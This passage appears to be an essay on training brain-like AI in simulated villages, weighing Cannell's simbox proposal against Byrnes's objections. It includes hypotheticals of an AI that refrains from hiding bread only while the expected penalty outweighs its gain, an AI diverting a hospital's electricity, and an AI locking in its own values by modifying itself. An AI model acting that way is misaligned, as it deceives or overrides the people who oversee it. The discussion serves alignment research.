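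The best reply is that people are also part of reality and react to what the AI does. Someone who goes hungry while the AI is thanked will complain, warn their friends or try to have it switched off. A designer doesn't have to anticipate every bad value if the people affected will object.

However, an AI can change its behaviour in response to complaints without changing its values. Suppose the AI gains 1 point by hiding the bread, people catch it one time in five, and it loses 10 points when caught. The expected loss is 2 points, so it leaves the bread alone. If people later depend on the AI so heavily that it loses only 3 points when caught, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and it goes back to hiding bread.

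Children's values seem to respond to other people's reactions, presumably because innate drives make children care about approval and disapproval for their own sake. A brain-like AI could have a similar drive, and seeing a hurt look might then correct its values somewhat as finding a raw loaf corrects its beliefs. But the designer would have to build this drive and keep it from making the AI seek flattery. The drive would also work only when people noticed a harm and were willing to show it, and the frightened owner of the ladder was not willing to.

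This difference between values and skills is large but not absolute. The physical world corrects false beliefs in any agent that has goals, while people's reactions correct values only in an agent built to respond to them. Neither randomization nor simulation causes this difference. An AI trained in a real village could also learn to value gratitude, and a simulated village at least provides an accurate record of who was fed.

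### Choosing what doesn't matter

Varying a feature at random is safe only if the correct answer doesn't depend on it. An engineer can find out whether a block's colour affects how to turn it, but a designer may have to take a side in an old moral argument to decide whether a feature of a person should affect how to treat them.

Suppose, for example, that the simulator makes each villager a human, a pig or an octopus at random, and rewards the AI for relieving whoever is in most pain. The AI will learn that species makes no difference, so in the real world it may help a pig before a child who is in slightly less pain. Some people believe this is right, and many would be appalled. The designer could instead reward the AI for giving more weight to beings that can plan for the future. That would favour most humans over most pigs, but it would also teach the AI that a person with severe dementia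 counts for less. A simulator can easily separate species from mental capacity, for instance by giving a pig the mind of a child, but the designer still has to decide which of the two should count.

Kinship is just as hard to handle. Suppose two villagers are drowning and the AI is advising a father who has the only boat. If the simulator assigns family ties at random and the reward counts only lives saved, the AI learns to send him to whichever swimmer is easier to reach, even if the other is his daughter. People with a strictly impartial view of morality accept this, but many people think he may, or even must, go to his daughter first. A designer might want to let the father favour his family while forbidding the AI to favour the family that raised it. Someone would then have to write both rules into the reward.

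A past promise is even harder for the AI to take into account, because it may leave no trace in the present. On Monday the AI promises its last loaf to Ada, and on Tuesday it finds that Ben is slightly hungrier. If the simulator varies promises at random and rewards the AI only for reducing hunger, the AI will give the loaf to Ben. It will learn that a promise matters only if breaking it has bad consequences. Some utilitarians would agree, but most people would give the loaf to Ada unless Ben was starving. Even if the designer decides that promises matter, the AI still has to learn how hungry Ben must be before it should break one. Consent is similar, since what somebody agreed to yesterday can change what the AI may do today even if their needs haven't changed.

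The designer can hardly vary whether a being is simulated, because all the villagers are simulated. Rewarding the AI for meeting their needs treats simulated beings as if they mattered. An AI that learned this lesson might later divert a hospital's electricity to keep its old villages running. The designer could try to teach the opposite lesson, perhaps by giving the villagers video games whose characters don't matter, but the AI might then conclude that the villagers don't matter either.

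Cannell writes in the simbox essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that we should treat simulated AIs as we would want to be treated in their place, as far as the danger from unaligned AI allows. Designers could archive every agent of moral worth and revive it later. Cannell estimates that running a mind like a human's might eventually cost about $10 a year in electricity.

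Cannell also suggests that designers might avoid or fake suffering in the simulation. They would then not be causing real suffering in ten thousand villages, but it would be harder to teach the AI about need. If the villagers only seem to suffer, the AI earns reward for responding to imitations of need, which the round-headed puppets were supposed to teach it not to do.

Many other features are uncontroversial. People disagree about how much pigs and promises matter morally, but hardly anyone thinks the color of a drowning man's coat affects his claim to rescue. The same is true of the pitch of his voice and the style in which a simulator draws him, so a designer can randomize all of these without taking a controversial position. The designer still needs to take some care, because a white coat may show that someone is a doctor. The AI should be able to use that evidence without attaching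 importance to the color itself.

Randomizing only the uncontroversial features isn't neutral either. If every villager is human, the AI will still finish training with some attitude towards pigs, and nobody will have chosen it. A better option might be to reward the AI for asking the people concerned and respecting their answer. This would work for the father in the boat if there was time to ask, but not for the pig. It also assumes that the people the AI asks are the ones entitled to decide.

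This objection applies mainly to randomization, since a designer who builds a single village never has to state which features are irrelevant. It makes randomization a poor way to settle contested questions, but doesn't count against using it to teach an AI to ignore coats and voices. The contested questions still arise with a single village, where the AI's answers to them are left more to chance.

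### Concern that spreads too far

Randomization is supposed to keep the AI's concern from being too narrow, but it could make that concern too broad. If the inhabitants of ten thousand simulated villages have nothing in common except that they move, respond and seem to want things, the AI may come to care about anything with those traits.

Byrnes gave Cannell the example of a simple animatronic robot, like the ones in theme parks. Such a robot gives Byrnes a false "visceral impression of agency", and he would say that an AI was doing the wrong thing if it tried to empower every one it saw. More generally, Byrnes doubts that recognizing agency and maximizing other agents' empowerment are the simple, universal principles that Cannell takes them to be.

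Cannell defines empowerment as the information that actions carry about later events. By this definition, an animatronic dinosaur that can make eight distinguishable movements can have up to $\log_2 8=3$ bits of empowerment, and adding eight more movements raises the limit to 4 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the dinosaur wants anything, so an AI that relies on it could mistake the dinosaur for something that does. Ignoring faces and voices helps the AI recognize that stick insects want things, but the AI can still make this mistake about the dinosaur.

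Cannell replied that people also anthropomorphize things, empathize with animals and act kindly even towards imaginary non-humans. Cannell thinks this is best explained as a side effect of a very general, "arguably overly general" mechanism for aligning people with each other. On this view, the mechanism that lets people care about strangers also leads to some misplaced kindness towards robots.

That may be a good explanation of human kindness, but people also limit the mistake. An adult may wince when a toy dog falls downstairs, but knows that it contains only a motor and doesn't take it to a vet. The AI would need similar knowledge, and its concern would have to depend on that knowledge. The designer could encourage this by making some of the puppets more convincing, so that they plead for help and remember past kindnesses, but leaving clues from which a careful AI could discover that they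 had no needs. The designer would then have to explain what makes such a puppet different from a villager, when both are programs.

A value can also be too abstract for the beings it is supposed to serve. People want to enjoy themselves and avoid pain, as well as to have more options. Cannell notes that people sometimes choose death to escape suffering, which a being that sought only empowerment would never do unless it expected a better afterlife. An AI that cared only about other people's empowerment might refuse a sedative to a dying woman in pain, because she can do less when she is asleep. Cannell intends empowerment as an approximation to what others want, but it is a poor one in this case, and varying the villages wouldn't improve it if the reward measured empowerment in all of them.

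Skills can also generalize too far. A robot that has learned to pick up anything cylindrical may pick up a lit candle. The remedy for both values and skills is to train on counterexamples, so this difference between them isn't very deep. It matters most for borderline beings, because people may disagree about how to treat a sophisticated puppet but not about whether to grab a lit candle. Generalizing too far is also mainly a risk of varied training. An AI trained only in one village of cartoon characters is more likely to ignore a real person than to care about something it shouldn't.

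### When childhood ends

A robot's policy often stops learning once engineers deploy it. OpenAI's robot hand used its memory to adapt to each block, but its network weights did not change after training. A brain-like AI would keep learning for as long as it ran.

In January 2026 Byrnes revised an earlier discussion of how to raise such an AI, adding that designers can choose its childhood environment but not the real world, which will also train it. Parents often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but after years in a distant city the grown child may find that quite different habits and beliefs suit them better. Byrnes thinks that, as a starting point, we should "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because an AI that has spent long enough in the real world will settle into whatever suits its innate drives and its surroundings.

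A simple model of learning illustrates the argument. Let $v_0$ be the weight that the AI gives to other people's needs when it leaves the village, and $v^{*}$ the weight towards which its drives and its real experiences push it. If each experience closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining gap, then after $n$ experiences the weight is

$$v_n=v^{*}+(1-\alpha)^n\,(v_0-v^{*}).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.001, about 37% of the childhood's influence remains after 1,000 experiences, and less than 1% after 5,000. If $v^{*}$ is zero, the AI will end up indifferent to other people, no matter how many villages it grew up in.

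In this model, the long-run outcome depends on both the drives and the world. Byrnes points out that raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate human families has often ended in terrible injuries. Affection didn't supply the social instincts that the animals lacked. Byrnes's recipe for an AI with good values therefore includes both appropriate drives and appropriate experience, starting with working out the drives.

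Cannell puts more weight on experience. His simbox essay describes the brain as a universal learning machine and argues that we control the risks of AI mostly by controlling what the AI experiences. One section opens with the Jesuit saying about having a child for the first seven years. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes contrasts the universal-learning view with "evolved modularity", the theory that the brain contains many separate innate algorithms for language, physics, social relations and so on. Byrnes also thinks that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so evolved modularity isn't the source of their disagreement about childhood.

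The disagreement may depend on whether a drive stays attached to a concept. In Cannell's design, a drive attaches to the AI's model of what others want and is supposed to stay attached. If Byrnes's Thought Assessors keep learning in adulthood, the same attachment could weaken when the real world stops providing the innate signals that formed it.

Byrnes still concludes that the childhood environment is well worth thinking about, for several reasons. People who grow up in very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in an orphanage can do lasting harm. An AI may take irreversible actions long before the influence of its childhood disappears, if it ever does. In the model above, 90% of that influence remains after 100 experiences. An AI can also modify itself more easily than a person can, so it might make its childhood values permanent before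 experience changes them. Its childhood could also be far stranger than any human's.

An AI that keeps learning will probably also discover that its early training took place in a simulation. Herd's *Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that broader training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner. After learning that the village was simulated, the AI could still accept that a frightened nod isn't consent, because the reasons for that don't depend on the village being real. But it might reject the lesson that Ada needed help because she was in pain if the designer had faked her pain.

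Continued learning would also be a problem after a childhood in a real village, so it isn't an objection to simulation specifically. But it is a strong reason not to release a brain-like AI and expect its upbringing to keep it good indefinitely. Continued learning is less of a problem if only the design leaves the simulation, because the new AI grows up among the people it will live with. The simulated tests would then have to continue well beyond childhood, into years that the designers hadn't arranged to bring out the AI's best behaviour. Otherwise, they would measure $v_0$ and reveal little about $v^{*}$.

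### A simulation without people

Byrnes also asked Cannell whether the simbox would contain actual humans. Without them, the AI would be unprepared for the beings that mattered most, but if they were included, someone would have to keep them safe.

Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue in *Virtually Impossible* that simulated humans can't yet replace real ones in psychological research. To do so, simulated humans would have to resemble real people in how their minds work, their surroundings and bodily experience, their personal and evolutionary histories, their social and cultural contexts, and their institutions. Researchers can't simulate everything, so they have to argue that whatever they leave out is irrelevant.

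Consent often depends on institutions, which might seem the easiest of these to leave out of a simulated village. In a hospital, a signature on a form can count as consent, and a parent may be able to sign for a child. An AI trained in a village with no hospitals or laws might understand that a nod can mean consent but not know what a guardian is.

Kugele and colleagues also explain why realistic behaviour isn't enough. After watching a pocket watch for a few hours, a programmer could write a digital copy whose hands moved exactly the same way. The real watch would stop after a few days unless somebody wound it, but the copy would keep going. Similarly, a program could make villagers nod, thank and complain as often as people do, but still get their reactions wrong in circumstances its makers had never observed, such as years of living beside a powerful AI.

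Their figures on animal research are also a reason for caution about Kalai's comparison between simulated tests and medical tests on animals. Fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals led to successful treatments for people. One drug caused catastrophic organ failure in people at a dose 500 times lower than had been safe in animals.

Cannell replies that the simulation doesn't need to contain people if its scenarios and agents cover a wide enough range. This has some merit, because the village AI needs less from a simulation than a psychologist does. A psychologist using one to find out how people grieve needs virtual humans who grieve as people do. The AI could learn what human grief looks like after it arrived, if it had already learned to find out what distresses whoever it is dealing with.

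It is hard to know when the range is wide enough. Suppose that how one should treat a being depends on several independent traits, and that the villages have a 90% chance of including the human version of each. With 10 traits, the chance of including all the human versions is about 35%. With 50 traits, it is about 0.5%. The AI can learn many of the missing ones later, but some are dangerous to learn through mistakes, such as the fact that people may be too frightened to refuse.

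Cannell aims to make releasing these AIs about as safe as adding new humans to the world, and doesn't demand perfect coverage. But new humans have human bodies and drives, and they spend years among people before they can do much damage. An AI from the villages might have none of these safeguards.

This problem is an objection to simulation because a real village would not have it, and randomization partly answers that objection. The designer could also involve real people in the AI's upbringing. Cannell would let some enter the simulation as characters who guide the first agents, although human players bring risks because they have their own motives. Involving people would also slow the training. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI might run 1,000 times as fast as a person and go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training included 2,000 hours of conversation with people,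 one after another, the conversations alone would take 83 days. Several copies of the AI could save some of that time by holding conversations at once and pooling what they learned.

Byrnes suggests that an AI might do most of its social learning by watching videos of real people, which designers can speed up and label. The AI could learn a lot about human faces, customs and institutions this way. But people in a video can't react to the AI, so it would still have to interact with people directly to learn how they behave when they are afraid of it.
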